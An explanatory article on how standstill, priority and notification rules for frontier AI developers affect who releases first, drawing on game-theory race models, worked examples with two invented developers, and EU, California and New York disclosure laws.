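# Standstill and priority rules for competing frontier AI developers

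## What standstill and priority rules decide

A standstill rule bars a company from taking a certain step, such as completing a merger or selling a new medicine, until an authority has finished a review or a set period has passed. A priority rule sets the order in which an authority examines or approves companies that apply at about the same time. Regulators have used both for decades. The rules now matter for artificial intelligence because a few companies build very similar products within weeks or months of one another. A rule that makes them wait can keep the leader ahead, put a rival first, or change nothing.

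The products are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Laws often define them by the amount of computation used to train them.

Comparisons with other industries can easily mislead because a safety review usually judges each model alone. In October 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was circulating a draft bill in Washington. Under that draft, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. That test doesn't depend on whether a competitor has a similar model ready or filed its papers earlier, so two developers can both pass it.

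A priority rule among AI developers normally decides only who gets approval sooner, but when applicants exclude each other, it decides who gets approval at all. For example, two broadcasters cannot both use the same radio frequency in the same town because their signals would interfere, so the licensing authority has to pick one.

The distinction has exceptions. If an authority has only one team able to run the dangerous tests, some developers have to wait for that team, even though all of them may eventually pass. A legislature could also make AI developers exclude each other, for instance by capping the number of large models that companies may train in a year, and the radio comparison would then fit much better.

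### From a training run to public release

A law can intervene before the start of a training run, the computation that produces a model. At that point nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do, so an authority can judge only the plans, the security of the site and the size of the run. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation that includes mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, as reported in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough* (2026).

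When the training run ends, the developer's staff can begin using the model internally. They test it, write software with it and use it in the research that leads to the next model. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models have reached the point of writing most of the code at major AI companies. A law could bar internal use entirely, or only the use of a new model to build its successor. The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) that Anthropic has adopted a rule of the narrower kind for itself, a 14-day wait. Amodei's outline for legislation includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days at the same point.

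The next stage is release, when people outside the developer get access to the model. Many developers release a model first to a few selected organisations, called trusted partners, and later to the public. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), adds a US government review before both steps. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House Executive Order on Frontier AI Cybersecurity* quotes the relevant passage, under which agencies get access for up to 30 days before developers plan to release a model "to other trusted partners".

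The scheme is voluntary. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, from the law firm Taft, quotes a clause that disclaims any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. Taft also notes that developers and the government would choose the trusted partners together, which creates a second queue, among customers. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, from the law firm Fenwick, points out that the criteria for becoming a partner are still undefined and that they matter a great deal to businesses whose edge depends on early adoption.

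What an authority can do after a model's public release depends on how the developer released it. Most frontier models run on the developer's servers, and the developer can switch off access, as Anthropic did with two models for nearly three weeks in June 2026 because of American export controls. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can run a copy and nobody can recall the model. An authority can therefore intervene usefully only before the parameters are published.

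These stages can take a long time even when no law delays them. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post about Anthropic, cites Amodei's statement that the company held its Mythos model back from February to June 2026.

### Notification, standstill, clock and queue

The four basic terms are easiest to tell apart in an example with two invented developers, Alder and Birch. Alder finishes a model on 1 March, and Birch finishes a similar one on 22 March. A lead is how much earlier one developer is ready than another, so Alder has a lead of three weeks.

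Suppose first that the country has only a notification duty, a duty to tell an authority about a model. Alder sends in its description on 1 March and can release the model the same afternoon. The authority gains information that may be useful, but the duty does not by itself forbid the release.

If the rules also bar release for 30 days after filing, Alder cannot release before 31 March and Birch cannot release before 21 April. Both are delayed by a month, and Alder is still three weeks ahead.

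That outcome depends on the review clock, which is the time an authority has to decide, along with the rules on when that time starts, stops and runs out. Say the authority notices on 10 March that Alder has left out some test results, and stops the clock until they arrive on 7 April. Alder has used nine of its 30 days, and the remaining 21 take it to 28 April. Birch sent in a complete file and released its model a week earlier. Nobody at the authority decided that Birch should win. (With a longer lead or a shorter stop Alder would have stayed in front.)

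A priority rule matters if the authority can examine only one model at a time. If the authority takes files strictly in order of arrival, Birch must wait behind Alder even while Alder looks for its missing results. If it takes complete files first, Birch goes ahead. The safety test may be identical under both rules.

A standstill also differs from a power to stop a model, because it makes the developer wait unless and until the bar lifts, while a stopping power lets the developer go ahead unless somebody intervenes. Anthropic's October draft would create a stopping power. CNA reports that the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, and that no other agency could suspend its development, deployment or internal use. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill that The News International mentions in *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, would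 also let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models.

The difference is clearest when an authority is slow. The developer loses sales if it has to wait under a standstill, whereas a possibly dangerous model stays in use if the authority only has a stopping power. Anthropic has now publicly backed both approaches, since its chief executive proposed the 60-to-90-day wait about six weeks after news of the draft bill came out.

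### Questions to ask of any regime

Five questions are more useful for predicting who will finish first under these arrangements than the labels "review" and "oversight", which officials and journalists tend to apply to all of them.

- Which step does the law freeze? A bar on release leaves the developer free to use the model internally and to train the next one. Anthropic's 14-day rule is close to the reverse. As Tech Trenches describes it, the rule covers research aimed at making future models more capable, and exempts work on safety and security.
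- For whom? A law may bind every developer above some threshold, or only those who volunteer. Under the American order, according to Taft, agencies are to set the threshold with a classified process that measures a model's ability in cyber operations. If a threshold of this kind triggers a wait, the first developer to cross it will wait while a rival just below it does not.
- For how long, and counted from when? Thirty days from the filing of a complete dossier is a different rule from 30 days before a planned launch, because in the second case the developer may be able to use the same weeks for its own final tests and lose nothing.
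- What happens if the authority is late? The law may treat silence as approval, in which case an understaffed office will let through models that it has not examined. It may instead keep the bar in place until a decision comes, and then the same understaffed office can hold up a harmless model for months. Some middle way is possible, such as an extension that only a court can grant.
- Whom does the authority examine first? It could go by date of filing, by completeness, by the apparent danger of the model or by lot, or it could examine everyone in parallel if it has the staff. A law that leaves this open still produces an order. The order will just depend on staffing and office habit.

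The effect of each answer depends on the others. A generous deadline does little harm to a leader if its rivals face the same one, but even a short deadline can do a lot of harm if it applies only to the leader.

### Why being first matters, and what haste may cost

Customers move to new models quickly. When Anthropic published the prospectus for its November 2026 public share sale, more than 80 percent of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, Yeni Şafak reports in *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

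That figure is a little weaker as evidence than it looks, because some of those customers will have moved from an older Claude to a newer one, and they might have waited a month for it. According to the same report, none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has kept the market lead for long, which is better evidence that customers switch between companies. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentator's close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to 45 percent in the third quarter. He links the slowdown to a period when its models compared poorly with OpenAI's, though he also mentions claims that it was seasonal.

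Closed developers also face competition from open models, which trail theirs by only about four months, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Yeni Şafak. A 90-day wait that bound only the closed developers would use up most of that lead. They would also still have to pay for computing during a standstill. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $417 billion on chips and servers, and it owes the money whatever happens to its business. It could use the computers for other work during a standstill, so its loss would be smaller than the rent.

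Outsiders can't easily tell how much a developer loses by delaying. In the statement that Tech Trenches quotes, Amodei said that holding Mythos back gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Yet when Anthropic announced in November that it had postponed its next training run by at least six weeks, its shares rose about 7 percent that morning. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, as the blog concedes, so the rise is only weak evidence against the idea that investors punish every lost week.

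Developers also have a reason to be first that has less to do with customers. If a new model speeds up AI research, the developer who has it first also starts first on the next model, and its lead can grow. On Mowshowitz's reading, the core of Anthropic's business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. The claim deserves some caution because it comes from one commentator's paraphrase of a prospectus, where companies list everything that might go wrong. But if it is even roughly right, internal use may matter more to the race than release does, and a standstill on release alone would not restrict the more important step.

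Rushing may make AI models less safe because testing them and fixing the problems found both take time. Anthropic warns in its prospectus, according to Yeni Şafak, that its precautions may make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals who accept no such limits. It also warns that its growing use of AI in its own research may advance its models' abilities faster than it can develop and validate the matching safeguards, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). A developer in this position has a reason to cut testing short even if everyone who works there would prefer not to.

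Slowing the leader may not always help. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that commercial competition drives a real "race to the bottom", but he argues that a careful company can raise its rivals' standards by example, especially when it is ahead. He also admits that a company in the lead speeds up the whole field. The argument suits him because he runs one of the competing companies, though that does not make it wrong. If he is right, a rule that makes a careful leader lose its place could leave the public less safe than no rule at all, while requiring every developer to wait equally would allow time for testing without giving the lead to whoever tests least.

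## How a delay changes who finishes first

In the example of Alder and Birch, Alder spent 28 days longer than Birch getting through the authority. Its lead was only 21 days, so it came second. Whenever two developers have to wait, the leader finishes second if its extra delay is longer than its lead.

### The finishing-time condition

A developer's finishing time is the first day on which it may release its model. Three quantities add up to it:

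finishing time = readiness + waiting + review

Readiness is the day the model is finished. The developer's delay is waiting, the time the file spends in a queue or with the clock stopped, plus review, the time the examination takes. The leader stays first only if its delay is less than its lead plus the follower's delay.

A delay that both share equally therefore cancels out, however long it is.

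Suppose developer A is ready on day 0, developer B is ready on day 20, and a review takes 30 days. The rules below differ only in which developers the authority reviews and when.

| Rule | A finishes | B finishes | A's delay minus B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel reviews | day 30 | day 50 | 0 days |
| One review at a time | day 30 | day 60 | −10 days |
| B exempt | day 30 | day 20 | 30 days |
| Parallel reviews, but A fails and needs a second review of 90 days | day 120 | day 50 | 90 days |
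| One review at a time, by filing date, and B files an unfinished model on day −1 | day 59 | day 29 | 50 days |

A's lead is 20 days, so A loses wherever the last column exceeds 20.

When developers are reviewed one at a time, a lead shorter than a review grows to the length of a full review. B arrives on day 20 and waits ten days for A's review to finish, so A's lead grows from 20 days to 30, although nobody meant to favour A. The effect is larger for a third developer that is ready on day 25. Its review would start on day 60 and finish on day 90, so its gap behind B would grow from five days to 30.

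If A fails its first review, the order in which A and B finish depends on how a single examining team handles resubmissions, which the table doesn't show. If A keeps its place, its second review runs from day 30 to day 120, and B finishes on day 150, even though B's model may have nothing wrong with it. If A has to go to the back of the queue, B finishes on day 60 and A on day 150.

In the last row, B's model isn't ready until day 20, but by then 21 of its 30 days of review have run, so only nine days of delay remain. A, meanwhile, waits 29 days behind a model that was unfinished when B filed. B can do this only if the authority accepts a file for an unfinished model, which a careful authority might well refuse to do.

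Reviews also vary in length, so even a rule that treats every developer alike can reverse the order by chance. Suppose each parallel review is equally likely to take 10 or 50 days, so the average is still 30. A finishes on day 10 or 50, and B on day 30 or 70. B finishes first if A's review takes 50 days and B's takes 10, which happens one time in four.

A deadline limits this kind of accident but can cut an evaluation short. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposal under which an American government body, CAISI, would have to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could ship once the deadline passed even if the evaluation was incomplete. The requirement would therefore be effective only to the extent that CAISI had the capacity to finish evaluations on time. In the example,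 a deadline of 35 days from filing would let B leave the single-file queue on day 55 instead of day 60, after 25 days of examination instead of 30.

### How long leads last

How much a one-sided delay of 30 or 90 days matters depends on how far ahead leaders usually are. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into a capability index and records which model scores highest at each date. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Seventeen more models had taken the lead by June 2026, each holding it for a median of about seven weeks.

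If a developer leads by 49 days, a 30-day review that applies only to that developer would cut its lead to 19 days, and a 90-day review would put it 41 days behind. Of the 17 models, only OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini, which led for 98 and 96 days, would have stayed ahead after a one-sided 90-day review, each by about a week.

A model's time at the top is only a rough measure of its developer's lead, however, because the next record holder can come from the same company. OpenAI replaced o1-mini with o1, so it held the top for 194 days across the two models. It also followed o3-pro with GPT-5 in the summer of 2025 and held the top for at least 119 days in a row. For a rule that freezes all of a company's new releases, those longer periods are a better comparison than seven weeks.

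A rival can catch up in practice without taking first place on the index. Claude Fable 5 appeared 47 days after GPT-5.5 Pro and scored 161.0 against 161.3, a difference far inside the margin of error, but GPT-5.5 Pro stayed in first place. Conversely, Epoch counts any rise in the score as a change of leader, and it notes that several spells in first place would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

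The index also uses release dates, but the finishing-time condition depends on when models are ready. A developer may finish a model months before releasing it, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Seven weeks is therefore best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate. It suggests that a one-sided delay of a few days will rarely change the finishing order and that one of three months usually will.

A pause in training can delay a laboratory by less than the length of the pause. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories whose stock of computers doubles every six months whether or not they are training, so a laboratory that pauses resumes with more computers than it had when it stopped. On Gan's figures, capability research at full speed takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in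 every field. His growth equation implies that a three-month pause at the start would delay the end by about 1.1 months, while the same pause at month 15 would delay it by about 2.6 months.

A leader seven weeks ahead would still finish first after the early pause, but not after the late one. This calculation assumes that the paused company keeps buying computers at the same rate, which investors might not allow. Buying more computers can't make up time lost to a standstill on release, because the model is already finished.

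### What models of racing add

The arithmetic so far assumes fixed readiness dates. But developers choose how fast to work and how much to test, and a delay may change those choices. Economists and AI researchers have built formal models of such races, though most of the models don't include a regulator.

The best-known model is from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability c at random between 0 and some maximum μ, then picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures how much the teams mind losing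 to each other.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can catch up only by cutting its own safety to s − Δ. Winning at that level is worth s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). These are equal when s = Δ/e. If the leader chose a higher level of safety, the second team would cut its own and overtake. The most safety the leader can choose without being overtaken is therefore proportional to its lead.

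Armstrong and colleagues did not put a waiting period into the model, but it is easy to see what one would do if it acted as a deduction from a team's score. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.4, the leader chooses s = 0.4. A deduction of 0.3 from the leader alone would shrink the effective lead to 0.1 and its safety level with it. The same deduction from every team would cancel out and leave safety at 0.4. So on this model a one-sided standstill makes the race more dangerous, and a common one does nothing to make it safer, unless the review itself catches dangerous models. (Capability is not measured in days, so the translation is loose.)

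*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reproduces an earlier game by Domingos and Han in which companies repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. In each round, each company earns 1.0 if both play safe and 2.0 if both play unsafe. If they differ, the unsafe company earns 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. Unsafe development therefore earns a company 1.4 more per round whatever its rival does. The race lasts nine rounds on average. At the end, each company risks losing everything it has earned, including any prize, and the risk depends on how often it played unsafe.

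Leaving the prize aside, two companies that always play unsafe earn twice as much as two that always play safe, so playing safe would earn them more only if the risk of losing everything by playing unsafe exceeded one half. A fixed wait after the last round would not change the 1.4, however long it lasted. A review that detected unsafe choices and rejected the model could change behaviour, because it would add to the expected loss from playing unsafe.

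*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines when a regulator should step in. It separately derives the conditions under which safe behaviour is best for the group and those under which evolution selects it, meaning that it spreads because developers copy whatever succeeds. The case for regulation is clearest when safe behaviour would be best for the group but doesn't spread. If it would spread anyway, a standstill would mostly bring drawbacks.

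#### Races in which everyone can lose

Several models from 2026 add a disaster that would ruin all the competitors. In Gan's model, three laboratories divide their computing power between research, safety and customers. Each bears only part of the danger it creates, and the odds of winning a commercial prize depend on who finishes first. When the laboratories race, they get through the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. A shared limit on the computing power they put into research would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the probability to about 4 percent.

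These figures deserve less weight than their precision suggests, because the 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan also tuned the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would race at the assumed speed. When he shortens the dangerous period to less than about 13 months, no strength of contest produces that speed.

Gan's more useful result for designing standstill rules concerns a laboratory that adopts the slower pace alone. Its rivals ease off somewhat but don't match it, so the risk falls by less than it would if every laboratory adopted that pace. Gan also argues that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September 2026, will not slow the race. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so each company still gains as much from going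 faster as it did before.

Can competitors hold back without any law? Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. They compare racing at full speed with pacing, in which the firms keep level with safety research. (AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses the word more broadly, for moderating when developers in a jurisdiction build AIs above a set level of capability.)

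Whether firms race or slow down depends on how dangerous racing is. If the risk is low, they always race, at least when they care enough about early profits. If it is high, each firm prefers to slow down even against a rival that never does. In between, both racing and slowing down can be stable, and a firm that slows alone may lose. In one numerical example, the leader earns 0.3448 by racing at once and 0.3396 by easing off until its rival catches up, a difference of only 1.5 percent but enough to make racing the better reply. A standstill that binds both firms would help most in this middle range, because each would accept the slower pace if it could count on the other to slow down too.

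Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that cheats can build a lead while developing a model internally, before its rival can respond. At intermediate risk, pacing lasts only if this hidden period is short enough. A bar on release could lengthen the period if the authority keeps filings confidential. If safety research moves at half the maximum speed of development, each extra 30 days of secrecy would let the cheating firm gain another 15 days' worth of full-speed work. Announcing each filing without its contents would avoid much of this, but rivals would also learn how close the race is.

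Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model, in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), has firms that run at a constant speed until they stop for good. A firm that sees its rival stop can safely stop too. If both observe each other perfectly, neither goes beyond the point where the risk of disaster first matches the proportional gain in profit from pressing on alone. If news of a stop travels too slowly, racing until disaster can become self-sustaining. But when the firms only half trust each other, faster news can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first. A legal bar on training that stops both on the same date would remove that temptation for as long as it lasted.

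Armstrong and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite about information. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, their formulas give a 50 percent chance of disaster when nobody knows any team's capability and 67 percent when everybody does. The results differ because each team in the 2013 model makes only one choice, and knowing that a rival is close gives it a reason to cut precautions. Firms in the 2026 models can respond to each other over time, so seeing a rival hold back gives them a reason to do the same. The later models are a better guide to the effects of a public register of filings if developers race repeatedly, as they do now, but shortly before a decisive release, learning that a rival is close could still lead a developer to cut precautions.

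#### Models with a delay or an approval step

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) examines how one laboratory decides how long to restrict a new model to the people who repair software before releasing it to everyone, including attackers. If both sides receive the model at once, the defenders gain nothing, because developing, testing and distributing a fix takes longer than writing an attack. A head start for defenders reduces the damage, and the laboratory weighs this against what it loses by releasing later. In the paper's calibrations, some head start is best for both the laboratory and the defenders.

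This model has only one developer, so the only cost of delay is forgone business. If a rival were 20 days behind, that cost would jump once the defenders' head start passed 20 days, unless the rival also had to give defenders a head start. The result supports giving defenders early access, but it can't show that a laboratory facing competition would choose to do so.

*Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) comes closer to an approval system. In it, a regulator either trusts developers to regulate themselves or requires verification before deployment, and a developer either moves quickly or takes care and risks falling behind. The regulator's choice captures whether a review exists, but it leaves out details that affect who finishes first, such as how many reviews the regulator can handle at once.

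### Does a known delay reduce haste?

Supporters of a standstill can argue that if everyone has to wait 90 days anyway, nobody gains by rushing. Sceptics can reply that developers will rush to file instead. The worked example can test both claims.

Suppose reviews run in parallel, each lasting 30 days and starting when a developer's model is ready. If developer A is ready on day 0, it clears review on day 30. If it skips ten days of testing and is ready on day −10, it clears review on day 20. It gains the same ten days it would have gained without a review, so a fixed wait on its own does not remove the reward for rushing. The wait also does little to reduce the value of the prize. At Gan's assumed discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, a prize that arrives three months later loses about 0.75 percent of its value. The loss could be larger if models go out of date quickly, but under a common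 rule their replacements are delayed too.

A common release date works better. If the authority collected every model filed by day 25 and released all that passed on day 60, A and B would finish together, and A would have no reason to hurry. Only developers close to the cut-off would gain from rushing. One that expected to be ready on day 27, for example, would have a strong reason to finish two days sooner. The drawback is that the leader would lose its entire lead, and therefore some of its reason to invest in getting ahead.

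The supporters' claim is strongest for tests that can run during the wait. Suppose A's last round of safety tests takes ten days. Without a standstill, A could release on day 0 if it skipped the tests and on day 10 if it ran them. With a 30-day standstill counted from filing, A can file on day 0, run the tests while it waits, and release on day 30, so skipping them saves no time. That benefit disappears if the authority requires the results with the file, because A would then file on day 10 and release on day 40. It can also disappear if repairing a fault found by the tests restarts the clock, because A then has a reason to test less thoroughly.

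Early filing is a problem whenever developers can start the clock before their models are finished. Even with parallel reviews, B can file on day −1 and finish on day 29, a day before A. But A can respond by filing on day −30, so that its review ends on the day its model is ready. B can do the same by filing on day −10. Each then finishes on its readiness date, as if there were no standstill, and neither gains anything by filing earlier. The review loses most of its value, however, because the authority has examined models that were still changing.

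Running only one review at a time intensifies the contest, because a developer can delay its rival by filing first. If A files on day −30 and B on day −31, A's review can't start until day −1, so A finishes on day 29, after B finishes on day 20. To be certain of finishing before B, A has to file by day −41, so that its review ends by day 19 even if B files first.

Economists call this pre-emption, in which each competitor acts earlier than it would like to act before the other. Fudenberg and Koh cite the timing games that Fudenberg and Tirole analysed in 1985 as an example. If first approval were worth $100 million more than second approval, and each day of premature filing cost $2 million in wasted preparation, each of two equal rivals would have a reason to file a day before the other until they were 50 days early. At that point, the cost of filing early would equal the gain from being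 first.

Each claim is therefore right about some rules, and both can be right about the same rule. Letting developers file before all the work is done removes the reward for skipping tests but creates a reward for filing early. An authority can reduce the second reward, while still removing the first, if it accepts a file once the training run has ended but before the safety tests are complete. B could then file on day −1 only if its training run was already over, and A could still test during the wait. A developer could still rush by ending its training run early to start the wait sooner, but this would leave it with a weaker model unless the authority let it resume training without filing again.

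## Duties to notify that do not hold up release

Filing early helps a developer only if the filing starts a waiting period that must end before release. The European Union, California and New York require developers to report on their frontier models, but their laws almost never make a developer wait after reporting. The laws differ in how early developers must report and how much the report reveals about a model's dangers.

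President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies training the largest models to give the federal government their training plans, security measures and safety-test results, but it did not require them to wait for an answer. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to be in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the two American states. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition or after "it becomes known that it will be met", according to the Commission's consolidated text of *Article 52*.

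A developer usually knows that a model will pass 10²⁵ operations before it does, because companies reserve computers for large training runs well in advance. A developer planning a run of 10²⁶ operations knows this before training starts, so its notice can reach the Commission months before the model's release.

The Commission learns little from the notification, which has to show that the model meets the condition for notifying. That depends mostly on how much computation the developer used. The developer can also argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to answer and doesn't bar release in the meantime.

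Developers give details about the model's dangers later, under the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that they can follow to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta declined, so the Code's deadlines don't apply to it. Each signatory writes a safety framework describing how it assesses and reduces severe risks across its models. The signatory must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market.

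The signatory must also send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report on each model by the time it goes on the market. The report contains the signatory's risk assessment and its reasons for going ahead. It may arrive up to 15 business days late if the signatory supplies an interim report at once and the AI Office considers that the signatory is acting in good faith. Customers may therefore have used a model for three weeks before the AI Office sees the full report.

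A developer must confirm its framework at least two weeks before launch, but nobody has to approve it. Because the framework covers the whole company, an established developer will have confirmed one long before its next model is ready, and only a newcomer might have to wait. Developers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there before they put a model on the market, according to *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a guide by the law firm Taylor Wessing. This too is normally a one-time task.

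The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under Article 93 it may request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw the model or recall it, and it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first. A developer that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer may sell the model until the Commission makes such a request. But the Commission would use this power against one developer at a time, so a leading developer could lose its lead.

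### California

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

A developer must publish a transparency report on its own website "before, or concurrently with, deploying a new frontier model" or a substantially modified one. The basic report includes the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. A system card, which developers already usually publish with a new model, is enough if it contains the same information. The developer doesn't have to send the report to the state,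 so this is strictly a duty to publish rather than to notify.

The definition of "deploy" covers making a model available to a third party for use, but not giving access mainly to develop or evaluate the model. A developer can therefore hand an unreleased model to outside testers without publishing anything. If a staged release first lets trusted partners use the model in their ordinary work, the wording suggests the report is due then, before the public launch.

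A large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It does so every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. According to a California Legislature analysis of the bill, amendments removed the underlying assessments from the public disclosure rules and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

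The quarterly schedule runs independently of any model's progress. A developer that starts using a new model the day after sending a summary might not have to report on it for almost three months, which is longer than the seven weeks for which a typical model holds first place on Epoch AI's index. (What a developer can do with the model during that time is a larger gap, and reporting doesn't close it.)

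Under SB 53, the attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish, makes a materially false statement or breaks its own safety framework. The act gives the state no power to delay or stop a release. It provides for injunctions only to protect employees against retaliation for reporting dangers.

### New York

The first version of New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, came closer to barring releases. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, a developer had to test each model before deployment for an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people. That version also prohibited deploying a model that would create such a risk, but it contained no standstill, because the developer judged its own model and could release it the same day if satisfied.

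When Hochul signed the bill, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and she had the text replaced. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaces the earlier article with one that takes much of its wording from California's law. It drops the risk-based prohibition. As in California, developers may release a model as long as they publish a transparency report before or at deployment.

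One bar survived in section 1428, which says no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file and its share of the regulator's costs paid. This applies even to training, so on paper it is stricter than a bar on release. But the statement is about the company, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a copy of the codified text, lists its required contents as names, addresses, major owners and people to contact. Developers renew it every two years, or sooner if the ownership of a model or other reported information changes. The text doesn't require the regulator to approve the statement before the developer goes ahead.

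The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, on top of unpaid costs and any other penalties under the act. The state may also take action against companies that don't register, but a spokesperson declined to explain how, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the registration portal for New York's RAISE Act opened on 10 November 2026. Large developers must register by 1 January 2027, when the act takes effect. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that on 17 November the attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI law.

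New York is stricter than California about reporting after release. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and the regulator must agree to any departure from quarterly reporting on internal use. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million for violations after the first. The regulator may add reporting and publication requirements by rule, but the act doesn't mention waiting periods among them.

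### Two developers a week apart

Suppose Alder and Birch, the two invented developers, are now only a week apart. Both are large American companies that have signed the European Code and already have safety frameworks and EU representatives. When each commits to its training run, it knows the model will cross all the thresholds.

| Step | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Commits to the training run | 2 November 2026 | 9 November 2026 |
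| Deadline to notify the European Commission | 16 November | 23 November |
| Deadline to register in New York | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Finishes the model and publishes or files its reports | 1 February | 8 February |
| May release in all three places | 1 February | 8 February |
| Full European report due, if the AI Office accepts a delay | 22 February | 1 March |

Neither developer spends any time waiting or under review, so Alder keeps its seven-day lead. If Alder uses the European extension, it can submit its full report two weeks after Birch's launch without affecting either release.

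The order can change if Alder is new to the Code. If it confirms its first safety framework on the day it finishes the model, it can't put the model on the EU market until 15 February, a week after Birch. It could still release in the United States on 1 February, ahead of Birch.

A developer could also lose the lead because of its own promises. California and New York both penalise a large developer for breaking its published framework. If Alder's framework requires ten days of outside testing after a model is finished and Birch's doesn't, Alder releases on 11 February, three days after Birch. The states didn't impose the ten days, but they can fine Alder for skipping them, which gives developers a reason to promise less. But both laws let a developer change its framework and publish the change within 30 days. On the plain wording, Alder could drop the ten-day rule on 1 February, release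 the same day, and publish the change with an explanation by 3 March.

Writing the reports is unlikely to matter as much. Neither state sets a minimum number of tests or a minimum report length, so a developer in a hurry can publish a short report. Otherwise, the order could change only if the Commission intervened. To put Birch first, the Commission would have to stop Alder's release or cut it short within a week of Alder finishing the model, without doing the same to Birch's.

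### The case for notification alone, and the case against

Notification has the advantage of creating no queue. If six developers finish models in the same month, all six can file and release, even if the office is too understaffed to keep up with the filings.

Supporters also argue that governments don't yet know enough to write stricter rules. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) presents SB 53 as a way to generate evidence. It contrasts the law with SB 1047, a broader California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Critics of that bill objected to new liability and compulsory shutdown capabilities. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, argues that governments may lock in policies that don't work if they act too early, but leave the public exposed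 if they act too late. SB 53 relies on companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and on public bodies to check their claims.

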